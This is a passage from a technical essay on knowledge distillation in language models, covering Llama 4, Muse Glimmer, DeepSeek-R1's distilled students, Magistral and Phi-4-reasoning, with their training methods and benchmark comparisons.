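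The same timing makes rare facts harder to learn. When a model first trains on a fact, it usually gives the correct token a low probability, so its soft targets pull the student away from the right answer. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with finished teachers. For the facts the teacher was least certain about, an equal mix of soft and hard targets pushed the student towards the correct token about half as strongly as ordinary training does. An unfinished teacher is uncertain about more facts, so the effect was probably larger for Maverick, unless Meta gave the hard targets more weight where Behemoth was uncertain.

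Probabilities computed during Behemoth's pre-training also can't reflect what Behemoth learned afterwards, including the significant improvements in reasoning and coding that Meta reports from reinforcement learning. Those improvements could have reached Maverick through post-training, or through the separate passes over new data if Meta used a later version of Behemoth for them, but Meta doesn't describe doing either.

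These findings conflict on how the teacher's weight should change over time. With a finished teacher, Peng and colleagues got a larger gain by lowering the weight steadily from 1 to 0 (4.1%) than by raising it from 0 to 1 (1.1%). The documentation of MaxText, a library for training language models, also recommends lowering it, because the teacher's errors "start to bake in" once the student has nearly caught up (MaxText's *Distillation*). But an unfinished teacher is at its worst at the start, so Anil and colleagues switched on their distillation loss only after an initial period. Lu and Liu found that better teachers generally deserve more weight, though the best weight for their 8B teacher fell again at 300 billion tokens. A sensible schedule for Maverick would probably have started low and risen as Behemoth improved, perhaps with a reduction at the end, but this is a guess from other people's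 experiments.

### What Meta has disclosed

Meta says Scout and Maverick are its best models yet "thanks to distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth". It mentions codistillation only for Maverick, where it reports "substantial quality improvements across end task evaluation metrics". It doesn't name the metrics or give the size of the improvements.

Meta also published no ablation. Checking its claim would require the scores of a Maverick trained on the same data without a teacher, a comparison the Gemma 2 team made at small scale. Comparing Maverick with Scout is no substitute, because Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters and trained on about half as many tokens.

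No later publication from Meta appears to report how much codistillation helped Maverick. Meta used the method again for Muse Glimmer in 2026, but that doesn't show how large the benefit was for Maverick. The paper by He and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, studies mixed losses in detail, but its main experiments use the fully open OLMo-2 models, with teachers that had already finished training and students of 1 billion parameters.

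How Scout learned from Behemoth is even less clear. According to Meta, Scout was pre-trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion, while Behemoth's mixture had "more than 30 trillion". If Behemoth's total was close to 30 trillion, its pre-training could have covered all of Maverick's data but could not have supplied targets for all of Scout's without repeats. That fits with Meta mentioning codistillation only for Maverick, but Scout could still have learned from Behemoth's probabilities on part of its data, or from text that Behemoth wrote.

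## Muse Glimmer: correcting the student on its own answers

Maverick learned from Behemoth's probabilities over text that other people had written, and the Gemma students learned from their own teacher's probabilities over such text during pre-training. For Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, Meta added on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own answers, including its mistakes.

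### How small slips grow

In an invented example, a student has a 0.01% chance at each token of writing something its training never prepared it to continue from, such as a wrong digit in the middle of a calculation. About one in ten of its 1,000-token answers will contain such a slip. If the student never recovers, its 1,000-token answers will have an average of about 48 tokens after the first slip, and its 2,000-token answers will have about 187, nearly four times as many. If it recovered at once, doubling the answer's length would only double its errors.

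Reasoning models write much longer answers than that. Muse Glimmer's answers averaged about 11,000 tokens across 15 of Meta's tests, and at that length the imaginary student would make at least one mistake in two answers out of three.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an old problem from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. A driving program trained only on recordings of good drivers has no examples of how to recover from the edge of the road. The usual remedy is to let the learner drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and train on the expert's replies.

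Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for language models. Tianxing He and three co-authors argued in 2019 that it may not be critical, while Agarwal and colleagues cite three other papers that link it to poor text.

### The student writes, the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a complete answer to a prompt, picking each token according to its own probabilities. The teacher scores the whole answer in a single forward pass. A program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, averages these differences over the answer, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average. The adjusted student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

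Suppose the student writes "17 × 6 = 112", and the vocabulary splits numbers into single digits. After "17 × 6 = 1", the teacher gives nearly all its probability to "0", so the training step raises "0" and lowers "1". At the positions after "112", the teacher's predictions are also conditioned on the mistake. If the teacher tends to correct errors, it will give a high probability to a phrase like "let me check that", and the student learns to go back, but if it tends to continue regardless, the student learns that instead. The student can therefore learn to recover only as well as the teacher recovers from the student's mistakes, and a strong teacher may have had little training in this because it rarely makes such mistakes itself.

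The student also has to write passable text before the teacher's scores are useful. Agarwal and colleagues began with students that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and developers use the method late in training for the same reason.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The usual measure of how far two probability distributions are apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two versions. With both models' probabilities taken at the same position in the text, they are

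$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_x P_T(x)\log\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_x P_S(x)\log\frac{P_S(x)}{P_T(x)}$$

Forward KL is Gemma 2's loss minus a constant that comes from the teacher's own uncertainty. In the milk example, forward KL was the 0.104 by which the student's loss exceeded the minimum. Reverse KL swaps the two models' roles. Both are zero when the distributions match, so a student that could copy its teacher perfectly would end up in the same place with either. If the student is too small to do that, the two can lead to different results.

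For example, the next token might be "colour" or "color". The teacher gives "color" a probability of 0.1% in a document that is clearly British and 50% in a document with no clues about which spelling it uses. The student is too weak to pick up the clues, so it has to give "color" the same probability in both documents.

| Student's probability for "color" | Forward KL, average of the two documents | Reverse KL, average of the two documents |
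|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 3% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Forward KL favours 25%, the average of the teacher's two values. A student trained this way covers everything the teacher might write, but it uses "color" in a quarter of British documents, where the teacher would use it once in a thousand times. Reverse KL favours about 3%. That student seldom writes anything to which the teacher assigns a very low probability, but it has almost stopped using "color" in the documents where the teacher would use it half the time. Researchers therefore call forward KL mean-seeking and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a peak in a distribution.

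The choice between forward and reverse KL affects how much of the teacher's behaviour a student keeps. A student trained with forward KL keeps the variety but also produces some continuations the teacher would never write. Reverse KL drops behaviour that the teacher shows only some of the time.

The direction of the divergence can be chosen separately from whether the teacher or the student writes the text. Agarwal and colleagues' basic on-policy method uses forward KL, but they also tested reverse KL and several mixtures, and found that the best one depends on the task. Forward KL did well on arithmetic, while reverse KL was much better for general instruction following, which they suggest is because it makes the student concentrate on the main thing an instruction asks for. In summarisation, the mixtures closest to reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries, and the difference shrank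 when the student wrote with less randomness.

### From Google's experiments to Gemma

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented this work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77, 250 and 800 million, all from Google's older T5 family. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

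In the arithmetic test, the teacher solved 27.9% of a set of school word problems and the 250-million-parameter student began at 10.2%. Students trained only on their own solutions did better than those trained on a fixed set of worked solutions or on a mixture of the two. In summarisation, the smallest student learned more from 5% of the articles, without human-written summaries, than it did from ordinary distillation on all the articles with their summaries.

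The gains were far smaller when the aim was a general assistant. On two broad sets of exam-style and reasoning questions that the students had not trained on, on-policy distillation added 1 and 2 percentage points. The teacher had started almost 17 points ahead of the student on the exam questions. All these models are also tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works than of how much it helps a model like Glimmer.

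Google soon used the method in post-training Gemma 2, and probably Gemma 3. The Gemma 4 report no longer cites Agarwal and colleagues' paper, but four of the paper's authors helped write the report. This overlap makes it slightly more likely that Gemma 4 was also trained with the method, although people often work on projects that don't use their earlier methods.

### Glimmer's pre-training

Meta outlined Glimmer's training in August. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta first distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark's outputs, then trained it further on longer and agent-heavy data, and finally fine-tuned it with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. (An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools such as a browser or a code editor.) Meta's technical report of 26 October, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes the training in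 more detail.

Glimmer is a dense model, so every token uses all of its language weights. Meta compared dense and mixture-of-experts designs that would fit in the same 32 GB of memory and found that the dense ones used training compute 2 to 2.5 times more efficiently. The teacher is a mixture of experts. If it has the same shape as Muse Spark Open, the version Meta has since published, 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters are active for each token, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Glimmer would then be about 28 times smaller than its teacher but need almost two-thirds as much computation per token.

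Codistillation therefore had less computation to save than it did with Llama 4. By the rule of thumb used for Behemoth, running the teacher separately over Glimmer's training text would have taken about half as much computation as training Glimmer, compared with 5.6 times as much for Behemoth and Maverick. Meta still reused the forward passes from Muse Spark's pre-training.

Meta trained Muse Glimmer only to minimize KL divergence from the teacher for the first 95% of pre-training, and only to predict the actual next token for the last 5%. For Llama 4, it had blended soft and hard targets.

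The switch corrects an error that comes from keeping only the top logits. Suppose the 256 likeliest tokens hold 96% of the teacher's probability at some position. Calculating probabilities from those tokens alone makes each about 4% too high and gives the other 201,792 tokens in the vocabulary a target of zero. The error goes the same way at every position, so training on more of these targets does not average it out. Real text contains rare tokens at their true rate, and training on it restores some of their probability. Meta planned its dense design around 550 training tokens per parameter, which would make roughly 14 to 16 trillion tokens in all and 700 to 800 billion in the last 5%.

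Like Peng and colleagues' most successful schedule, Glimmer's moves from soft to hard targets, but much later and all at once. For most of pre-training, it also relies only on an unfinished teacher, which harmed Peng and colleagues' students. As with Behemoth, the likely explanation is that Muse Spark became a good model early in its run. Meta has not published a comparison with other schedules, or with a Glimmer trained without a teacher.

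### Mid-training on agent data

Between pre-training and post-training, Meta put Glimmer through two further phases. In the first, Meta trained it on ordinary text mixed with synthetic data, including reasoning traces and worked solutions. Meta kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) low because Glimmer got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text as it improved on the synthetic data.

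In the second phase, Meta extended the length of text Glimmer can handle from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added transcripts of agents using tools to the training data. It trained on the text alone in this phase because it considers the teacher's logits less reliable on long, agent-centred data. That may be because Muse Spark saw little data of this kind in its own pre-training. Logits are the richest signal a teacher can give, but Meta did not use them to train the agentic skills it most wanted Glimmer to have.

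Meta generated much of this data with software. Its pipeline creates a fictional person with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, calendar entries and documents, then gives an agent tasks to do in simulated versions of the person's apps. Meta discards failed attempts. When an attempt succeeds, Meta doesn't train the student to produce the parts it judges bad, such as a clumsy tool call, but the student still reads them and what followed.

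### Post-training

Meta started with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of human and synthetic examples, including high-scoring transcripts from Muse Spark. It took these transcripts from several of Muse Spark's reinforcement-learning runs and from a range of points within each run, favoring later points. Unlike the logged logits, the transcripts reflect what Muse Spark learned from reinforcement learning.

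To train Glimmer on privacy, Meta gave Muse Spark detailed instructions about what information to share with whom, then trained Glimmer on the answers without the instructions. Glimmer thus learned to do by default what its teacher did when told to. A student trained this way can differ from its teacher by design, and comparisons of the two models' behaviour need to account for that.

In the next stage, on-policy distillation, Muse Spark scored Glimmer's answers. Meta's one-paragraph description of this stage doesn't give the direction of the KL divergence or the amount of text involved. The direction isn't clear from the citations either, which include Agarwal and colleagues, who tested both directions, and MiniLLM, a 2023 method that uses reverse KL.

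In the last stage of training, Meta used reinforcement learning to reward Glimmer for correct reasoning, completed tasks and answers that people prefer. It also penalised long answers by different amounts so that users can choose how much the model thinks. At this stage, a student can surpass its teacher. Agarwal and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation in a 250-million-parameter student, and its summaries were more faithful to the source articles than those of a teacher 12 times its size. Glimmer likewise got some of its abilities from Muse Spark and others from its own practice.

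### How much the on-policy stage added

Meta reports that reinforcement learning works better after on-policy distillation and that, for a model of Glimmer's size, the method was superior to a recipe with reinforcement learning alone. Both claims describe the right experiment, since the comparison changes one stage and leaves the rest of the training in place. But Meta gives no figures for either, and doesn't say whether the recipe without distillation got extra reinforcement learning to make up for the missing computation.

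According to Meta, Alibaba's Qwen3 team also found that on-policy distillation worked better than imitating text the teacher had written. Together with Google's experiments, this makes it quite plausible that the stage helped Glimmer, but we don't know by how much. Meta measured the effects of several other choices, including the dense design and compressing the finished weights, and its main results compare Glimmer with similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of distillation.

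### Which Muse Spark taught Glimmer

Glimmer's developers don't give a version number for their teacher, and the title of the document they cite for it, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, doesn't include one. At least two later versions existed by the time Glimmer came out. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's description of version 1.2, published on 5 August, five days before Glimmer, as a coding-focused update to version 1.1 with much more training on coding tasks.

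The missing version number may matter less for pre-training than for post-training. Meta says 1.2 had more compute on coding tasks and more varied training environments, which sounds like additional reinforcement learning on top of an existing model. If so, all the versions may share one pre-training run, and the logged logits would be the same whichever version Meta had in mind. The transcripts came from many points in several runs, so that part of the training had no single teacher. The on-policy stage probably did, but its version is unknown. Five days would have been very little time to use the finished 1.2, although Meta could have used an unfinished version earlier.

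### The promised release

Ars Technica reported in August that Meta had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 in the "next few weeks". Meta did so after a little over nine weeks. Arab48, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2 with the additional safety training.

Outsiders can now run a Muse Spark model over any text and read its full probabilities at every position, which only Meta could do in August. On-policy distillation needs no other access to the teacher. A university group could train another small model with and without Muse Spark Open scoring its answers, and publish the figures that Meta left out.

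They could not do the same for Glimmer itself. Meta has published Glimmer's finished weights, compressed versions and a small add-on model that speeds up text generation, but its list of released files does not include the version of Glimmer from before the on-policy stage or the logits Meta recorded during Muse Spark's pre-training.

The hardware is a smaller obstacle. The two linked Mac Studios that Meta recommends have at most 1 TB of memory combined, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), but 816 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each need 1.6 TB. Anyone using that setup has to compress the teacher, which slightly changes the probabilities under test. Several companies rent access to the model, but they don't normally provide its full probabilities, so a careful test would need a server large enough to hold the uncompressed weights.

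## DeepSeek-R1: teaching small models with written reasoning

Google and Meta trained their students on probabilities, which normally only the teacher's owner can record. DeepSeek instead collected R1's written solutions to several hundred thousand problems and fine-tuned six small models, all built by other companies, on that text alone. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), mainly describes how the teacher learned to reason. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains how DeepSeek trained the students.

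### How the teacher learned to reason

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained mixture-of-experts model of the same size as R1, with 37 billion active parameters. It trained this model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, a program checked the final answers, and training made the correct attempts more likely. On AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

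This model, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and often switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore had people rewrite some of the traces in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and started again from V3-Base, training it on a few thousand of these examples. DeepSeek then produced R1 with a round of reinforcement learning, a large round of supervised fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

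The chatty first-person voice of R1's reasoning is a design choice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun at all, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek trained the students on a dataset it had made for an intermediate stage of R1's own training. It had the model produced by the first round of reinforcement learning answer each problem several times, and kept only the correct answers. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more, covering tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, came from the data pipeline for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek prompted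 V3 to write reasoning traces for some of them.

| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The whole set totals about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 1/5,000 of the number Meta used to pre-train Maverick.

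Writing the data was also cheap compared with making a teacher that could solve the problems. DeepSeek puts it at 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, out of $294,000 for turning V3-Base into R1. The base model had cost around $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

In one of DeepSeek's published examples, the problem is to find how many terms a sum of square roots must have for its smallest possible value to be a whole number. In the reasoning trace, the model starts with a geometric picture, moves to calculus and reaches a short formula for that smallest value. It then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified", and goes back over five steps before finishing the problem. The final answer repeats only the derivation that worked. A student trained on this example learns to produce both the trace,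 with its checking, and the answer.

An earlier checkpoint, not the downloadable R1, wrote these traces with help from V3. DeepSeek used the same examples to fine-tune the model that became R1, which then went through another round of reinforcement learning that the students did not get. A gap in scores between R1 and one of its students therefore reflects this extra training as well as the difference in size.

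### Six students from other companies

DeepSeek chose four base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama family, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The two smallest Qwen models are versions specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek trained each model for two or three passes over the full dataset, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example. It expected a substantial further gain from reinforcement learning but left it out to show what distillation does alone.

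This recipe doesn't require the teacher and student to resemble each other. The teacher is a mixture of experts, and all six students are dense. Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek use different tokenizers, which would make it awkward to match probabilities token by token. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student's own tokenizer splits that text into tokens again. The loss is the same as in pre-training, $-\log P_S$ of the next token.

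Text sampled from the teacher's probabilities pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as the full distribution would. But the student sees only one token at each position, where Gemma 3's students got 256 probabilities, so it needs more text to average out the noise.

Filtering makes the training data more accurate than the teacher's raw output. The teacher may solve a hard problem in only one attempt out of four, but the student sees only the correct attempts because DeepSeek discards the rest. The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps lucky guesses that follow faulty reasoning. Logits recorded over ordinary text can't be filtered this way.

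DeepSeek was less careful than Meta about keeping the teacher's identity out of the data. Its general examples include some about "self-cognition", meaning what the model is, so a Qwen or Llama model trained on them could plausibly introduce itself as a DeepSeek model.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

A developer could also train the small model without a teacher, using the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of its students, training it on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 512 attempts, for a total of over five million.

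| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH (500 competition problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the directly trained model on every test, with a lead of 25.6 points on AIME. The directly trained model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba. DeepSeek concludes that distillation takes less compute for small models and that direct reinforcement learning may never match its results.

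The comparison is fair in that both models started from the same weights. It excludes the cost of training the teacher, which a developer has to pay unless someone else has already trained one. It also tests only one way of doing reinforcement learning, and the choice of method matters a good deal.

### Why the traces beat the student's own attempts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. DeepSeek's method scores each of the 16 attempts at a question against the others:

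$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If one attempt in 16 is right, its $A_i$ is about +3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

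Suppose a small model solves a certain problem once in a thousand tries. If it makes 16 attempts, the chance that any succeeds is 1.6%, so it will almost never have a correct attempt to learn from. A larger model that succeeds once in four tries will almost always solve the problem at least once in 16 attempts. The small model can then train on all of the several thousand tokens in that correct attempt.

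DeepSeek's early failures fit this explanation. It first tried pure reinforcement learning on a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture of experts, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became longer and repetitive without becoming more accurate. The method started to work at 32B and above. DeepSeek suspects that V3-Base did well partly because its pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible attempts from the start.

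But the method can still work on a 7B model. In a later test, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B and raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose a model from August 2024 because OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, so no reasoning traces could have leaked into the pre-training data. The distilled 7B student scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model. A small model can evidently discover some reasoning on its own, but much less than it can learn by copying a teacher.

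Traces may also ease a problem that on-policy distillation is designed to solve, which is that a student trained on another model's text never practises recovering from its own errors. R1's traces contain many mistakes that the text later corrects. The mistakes are the teacher's, not the student's, but the corrections still give the student thousands of examples of backtracking.

### Magistral Small: a withheld teacher, and a different result

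The French company Mistral also trained a small model on written reasoning, using a teacher whose weights it did not publish. *Magistral* (2025) describes training that teacher, Magistral Medium, from an existing model by reinforcement learning alone, with no traces from any earlier reasoning model. Mistral then used Medium's traces to train Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, and released Small's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

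Some of those traces were correct solutions that Medium had written during its own reinforcement learning, which Mistral reused much as Meta reused Behemoth's forward passes. Mistral left out solutions from early in the run, when the reasoning was still short. It also limited the number of solutions per problem and gave extra weight to problems that Medium seldom solved, so that easy ones would not dominate. It added Medium's answers to a broad set of public prompts and made 10% of the data general instruction-following. Mistral then fine-tuned the small model with four passes through the mixture and finished with reinforcement learning.

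Mistral also trained the same 24B model with only one of the two stages, which allows a second comparison between training on traces and direct reinforcement learning.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Traces only | Both (Magistral Small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

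Here the two methods performed about equally well. Training on traces did better on programming and AIME 2025, and reinforcement learning did better on science questions and MATH. Mistral presents this as contradicting DeepSeek.

On AIME 2024, distilled models scored 72.6 at DeepSeek and 65.4 at Mistral, which is not surprising, since R1 was the stronger teacher. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 at DeepSeek and 65.8 at Mistral, which used a smaller model. The two companies' findings therefore conflict mostly because Mistral got a much better result without a teacher.

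Mistral credits its training system for the result, but its choice of problems may also have helped. It used a 24B model trained for the purpose to cut about 700,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard, so its small model would have met few questions that it always failed. Mistral may also have started from a stronger model. In a related experiment, its 24B starting checkpoint already solved 32.2% of AIME 2024.

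DeepSeek's claim that small models may never match distillation through reinforcement learning alone therefore looks too strong. The safer conclusion is that traces help most when the teacher is far ahead of what the small model could reach by itself. Adding reinforcement learning after distillation also raised the model's AIME 2025 score by 7.2 points, which supports DeepSeek's guess that its own distilled models had room to improve.

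### Phi-4-reasoning: another company's private model as teacher

Microsoft used another company's model as the teacher. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Microsoft's 14B model Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million pairs of prompts and answers, with reasoning traces generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. The data came to 8.3 billion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek's students were trained on. The model card, Microsoft Research's *Phi-4-reasoning*, describes the resulting model as open-weight.

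The team put most of its effort into choosing prompts, looking for questions just beyond what Phi-4 could already do. Many questions have no official answer, so the team treated a strong model's most common answer as correct, measured how often weaker models agreed with it, and kept the questions with a meaningful gap between the strong and weak models. It also preferred questions that need many steps over those that test recall.

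The team also compared R1 and o3-mini as teachers. With o3-mini at medium effort, the student did about as well as with R1, and its answers were shorter. High effort made o3-mini a consistently better teacher, but its traces were longer, so the team doubled Phi-4's maximum text length to 32,000 tokens to fit them.

A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems.

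| Test | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 63.1 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| OmniMath (olympiad problems) | 76.6 | 81.9 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | 67.1 | 69.3 | 77.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.8 | 53.1 | 68.8 |

AIME 2025 is the cleanest of these tests because the competition took place after the team had finalized its training data. The test has only 30 questions, and the team found that two five-run averages could differ by 5 to 10 points, so it averaged 50 runs. Both versions scored more than 50 points higher than plain Phi-4 on that test. Both beat their teacher, o3-mini, on OmniMath but trailed it by 15 points on programming. The extra practice was all mathematics and did not improve programming.

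For its safety examples, the team gave the teacher detailed written guidelines, then deleted them from the prompts before training the student, much as Meta did with Glimmer's privacy data. The student learned the behaviour from the teacher's traces, but it also tends to recite versions of the guidelines in its reasoning, which the team had not intended.

### Fewer traces and smaller students

In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 and used the new version's traces to train another student, based on the 8B model from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family. The method was much the same as before, but the teacher and the base model were both better.

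Other researchers asked how many of the 800,000 examples were necessary. The *s1* project, published early in 2025, fine-tuned a 32B Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. It solved about 57% of AIME 2024, helped by a method that makes the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop. DeepSeek reached 47.0% with its five million attempts and 72.6% with its full dataset. The comparison is loose, because *s1* started from the instruction-tuned version of the model and DeepSeek from the base version.

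So few examples probably go so far because the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the traces taught it to work at length and check itself. What Abdin and colleagues saw during training partly fits this. Their model picked up the format of a reasoning trace almost at once, but the quality of its reasoning kept improving for the rest of the run. A thousand traces may be enough to teach the habit, while further traces improve the model's skill.

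Small students also gain a lot from reasoning traces. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on distilled reasoning raised a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 43.3%. Training it to prefer better answers over worse ones then raised the score to 50.0%. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Microsoft added a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers when training a later reasoning model of the same size.

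Training on text alone can also fail at this scale. Mistral found that plain fine-tuning on traces left its 3B model brittle and wordy, often repeating itself and giving answers that never ended (*Ministral 3* (2026)). Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's 1.5B student did well at mathematics after plain fine-tuning. To address these problems, Mistral trained its model on the logits of a later version of Magistral Small, which made the answers shorter and the reinforcement learning that followed more stable. An outsider copying a withheld model could not have used this method, because it needs the teacher's logits.

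### What a service gives away when it shows its reasoning

A company that keeps a model's weights private can also keep its logits private, but anyone with an account can collect its answers. A thousand traces of the average length in DeepSeek's dataset total about 5 million tokens, a modest amount for one business customer, so a company watching for copying would have trouble telling that customer from any other. Collecting 800,000 traces would be far easier to notice.

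A company can make its model's answers less useful to copy by hiding the reasoning trace. OpenAI showed ordinary users only a summary of o3-mini's raw reasoning. It also guarded o1's reasoning. When Abdin and colleagues tested o1, prompts that asked it to think step by step tended to trigger refusals on policy grounds, so they had to use a plainer prompt.

The Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report says that o3-mini generated both the traces and the final answers in its dataset, but it doesn't make clear whether the traces are the model's raw reasoning or explanations it wrote when asked. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI and may have had access that other customers don't. Phi-4-reasoning therefore shows that a private model can teach an open one through text, but not that any customer could have done it.

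When the trace is hidden, a copier loses the record of searching and checking. In DeepSeek's example, the final answer contains only the derivation that worked, so a student trained on the answer alone would get no examples of doubt or correction. DeepSeek says that solutions written by people also often leave out reflection and verification. Phi-4's results also suggest that traces matter. Microsoft had pre-trained it on large amounts of synthetic text designed to teach reasoning, yet training on long traces still raised its AIME 2025 score by more than 50 points. The direct test would be to train two copies of one student on the same answers, one with the traces and one without.

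Hiding a model's reasoning also protects at most a company's lead over the best model that shows its reasoning. Since January 2025 anyone has been able to run R1 and read everything it writes, and Abdin and colleagues found it about as good a teacher as o3-mini at medium effort. In an experiment, Mistral fine-tuned the model underlying Magistral Medium on about 1.3 million R1 answers that other groups had already published, so it did not have to run R1 itself. After reinforcement learning, the resulting model matched R1 in mathematics and programming.

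A model can also learn from another model's answers without its developer intending it. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base on web pages and books, and acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose. OpenAI's users had presumably posted them, and OpenAI could not have prevented that by keeping its weights private.

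## How close the students come to their teachers

If a student scores 90 on a test and its teacher scores 92, the student looks like a nearly perfect copy. But if the same student would have scored 88 without any teacher, distillation did less than the scores suggest. Judging it takes three numbers: the teacher's score $T$, the student's score $S$ and the score $B$ of a baseline that had no teacher. The share of the gap closed is

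$$\text{share} = \frac{S - B}{T - B}$$

In this invented case the share is 2/4, or 0.5. A share of 0 means the teacher added nothing, 1 means the student matched the teacher, and a negative share means the student would have done better without the teacher. The share becomes unreliable when the teacher scores barely above the baseline, because a one-point change in any of the three scores can then change it a lot.

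The right baseline is the same student trained without the teacher, on the same data and with the same total computation. Almost no developer publishes this baseline. Google came close with its 2B ablation for Gemma 2, but it gave no matching score $T$ for the 7B teacher.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek comes nearest to supplying all three numbers. It tested R1 and the six students on the same questions, and it trained one of the six base models, Qwen2.5-32B, once on R1's traces and once by reinforcement learning with no teacher. DeepSeek reported these scores itself. Anyone with the hardware can check the scores for R1 and the six students, because their weights are public, but DeepSeek did not release the model it trained without a teacher.

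| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
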